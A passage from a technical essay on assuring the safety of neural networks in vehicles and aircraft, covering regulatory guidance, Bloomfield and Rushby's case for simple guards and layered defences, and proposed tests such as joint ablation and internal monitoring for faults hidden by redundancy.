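The National Academies' chapter on engineering with learned components lists redundancy among the basic tools of safety engineering, but describes it as something designers add to a system. The chapter treats each learned component as a unit and covers how often it is wrong, whether its uncertainty estimates are accurate, and whether it detects unfamiliar inputs. It doesn't discuss whether parts inside the unit compensate for one another.

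Some of its recommendations would still help. It calls for a separate team to collect the test data, and it predicts that interpretability and monitoring during use will become more important for learned components. It also calls for tools that let engineers see which parts of an image led to a decision, so that they can catch a network that recognises bears by the snow behind them. Those tools wouldn't show whether a network has a working backup, though, because two networks could rely on the same part of an image when only one of them has a backup.

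On open roads a system will keep encountering things it has never seen, so the National Academies recommend that developers detect these, collect examples and retrain the network. This could make hidden damage more likely, because each round of retraining could damage a part whose work another part can do. The tests the chapter proposes for the retrained network measure its outputs, so they could miss such damage.

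EASA, the European aviation regulator, has published guidance on machine learning that centres on "learning assurance". This includes controls on the training data and evidence that a model works on new inputs and stays stable under small changes to them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the car industry's safety standards to AI. Evidence about data and performance is necessary, but it can be equally strong whether or not the network has a fault that its other parts compensate for.

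### Putting a guard around the network

One response is to stop relying on the network for safety. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers should trust a critical component only if they understand its behavior almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for learned components, so they would surround the network with simpler systems, called guards, that check its actions and step in when it is about to do something dangerous.

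Their first argument is about the limits of testing. If a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running another $n$ hours without failing. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

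Aircraft makers avoid this problem because they also have reasons to believe that the design is free of serious faults. If they are 95% confident of that, $n$ hours without failure support a prediction of about $10n$ more. They can then test for 10,000 hours to cover the first 100,000 hours of service, and use that experience to justify the next stage. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this method works for learned components, because nobody can give the same kind of reasons to believe they are free of faults.

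A guard works best when it can check safety without learned perception. An ordinary navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area, whatever commands the network flying it outputs. Designers can also change the task to make a guard possible, for instance by running a driverless shuttle on rails. Such guards are accepted practice in some fields, and an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses them.

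The two-failure rule fits such a system fairly well, because a conventional guard has a specification, a failure rate and a test interval. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, and the guard fails silently at a rate of one in a million per hour. If engineers test the guard every 100 hours, the chance that it has failed when it is needed is at most 1 in 10,000. The two together then fail about once in a billion hours, provided their failures are independent. The developer now has to show that the network's error rate is one in 100,000 hours, which takes about 300,000 hours of driving without a dangerous error, or less than two weeks for a thousand cars.

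This calculation also shows why hidden faults in the network still matter. If the network loses its internal backups and a second fault then raises its rate of dangerous errors to one in 10,000 hours, the combined system fails ten times as often as planned, even though the guard works as before. Strictly, the 300,000 hours of testing apply only to the version tested, so an update would restart the count.

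A guard also compensates for the network's faults, so it can hide them. If it corrects the network without alerting anyone, the car keeps driving safely while the network gets worse. Developers should therefore record every intervention and investigate when interventions become more frequent. Bloomfield and Rushby note that logging may need the same care as other critical functions, though they have in mind investigations after a failure. The log would reveal that the network's decisions are getting worse, but not a fault that another part of the network still compensates for.

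The main difficulty with guards is perception. A guard for a self-driving car has to locate pedestrians, and the best way to do that is with another learned network. If the guard relies on the first network's view of the road, it will miss the same pedestrians. If it uses its own, the two may disagree and cause false alarms, and the second is no easier to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path.

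Simple emergency braking does not use learned perception, but it protects against only some accidents. One US study sorted accidents into 37 categories. In tests, current braking systems worked reasonably well against rear-end collisions but not at all against side-on collisions at junctions.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest using layers, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within limits, and a third, which is simple and thoroughly assured, can shut it down. In a car, the first two layers could use learning, and the third would be an emergency brake that rarely has to act. They don't claim that the first two would fail independently, because nobody can validate that and some situations are hard for any system. The image classifiers in the earlier experiments made strongly correlated errors, which supports this caution.

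For a language model that gives written advice, even the first step is hard. Nobody can write down in advance which sentences are safe, the way an engineer can define a drone's permitted area with coordinates.

### Looking for evidence inside the network

The other response is to gather evidence about the network itself. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective, and they see a continuous range between it and their own. They mention research that links groups of neurons to concepts, but think it is still some way from providing the understanding that assurance requires. Finding hidden faults is a more modest aim than full understanding. Three kinds of test could help, though these are inferred from research and are not established practice in certification.

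Joint ablation is the most direct method. A developer would choose a behaviour that matters for safety, such as braking for a pedestrian, remove the parts that normally produce it, and see which others take over and how much of the margin remains. The developer would then remove those parts as well, to find out how many losses the behaviour can withstand.

Scanning every pair of heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take only about a day on one processor. Such a scan uses a small set of prompts, enough to find pairs that matter a great deal but too few to establish an error rate of one in 100,000.

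The test has problems more serious than the work it requires. Removing an attention head is still a poor imitation of a head that malfunctions, and the tester still has to guess which parts are primary. Nobody knows how often such guesses would miss a backup in a driving network. There is also no agreed threshold for passing.

A bad result from such a test is therefore more informative than a good one. If removing two heads makes a network fail to detect pedestrians, the developer has learned of a specific weakness and can act on it. If no pair has this effect, removing three heads still might, as might a kind of damage that the test didn't include. I would not use a good result as evidence for a failure rate in a safety case, but leaving out a bad result would be misleading.

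Monitoring internal signals comes closest to what the FAA prefers, which is a device that reports a failure when it occurs. In the Colosseum example, a monitor that reads A's contribution could raise an alarm before B fails, with little extra computation. Range checks, which caught nearly all the harmful bit flips in image classifiers, are a simple form of monitoring.

To catch wrong values of normal size, a monitor could compare each head with its past behaviour on similar inputs, but it would also mistake unfamiliar inputs for faults. If each of 1,024 heads triggered a false alarm on one input in a million, about one input in 1,000 would trigger a false alarm. A car that makes ten decisions a second would have one about every 100 seconds. The FAA expects monitors to avoid such nuisance alarms and to be as reliable as the danger they guard against requires.

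These comparisons may be more practical in a workshop than on the road. Since the weights change only at updates, a developer can record each head's contributions on a fixed set of inputs before and after an update. There is no time pressure, and people can examine the differences. Monitoring on the road would still be useful for temporary chip errors and for inputs that the fixed set lacks.

Retesting after every change has the clearest precedent. When someone modifies a certified aircraft, the FAA requires at least an assessment of whether the existing safety analysis still holds. This matters because changes can expose latent faults in software, as recent changes did in an earlier British air traffic outage described by Ashmore and colleagues. The primary server shut down, and so did the backup, which ran the same software.

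For a network, the retest would have to include the same planted fault before and after the change, as in the test for backups lost to pruning. If substantial retraining has given the heads different jobs, the developer could compare the whole behaviour instead, for example by counting how many of the parts that matter most for braking can be removed before the network stops braking for pedestrians. If that number fell from one version to the next, the developer would have a reason to hold back the update, even if every ordinary test score had improved.

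Developers could also try to raise that number, for instance by training with dropout. If that worked, the network would tolerate more damage, but less of the damage would show in its outputs. An aircraft maker who adds a backup also has to add a way to detect when the first part has failed, and developers who add redundancy to a network should do the same.

The two positions serve different needs. A guard that works without learned perception makes the stronger safety case, because engineers can specify it, test it and quantify its reliability. Evidence from inside the main network then mostly helps ensure that the guard doesn't have to act too often. If the guard needs its own network to recognise pedestrians, that network can also contain covered faults, and engineers have to look for them there too.
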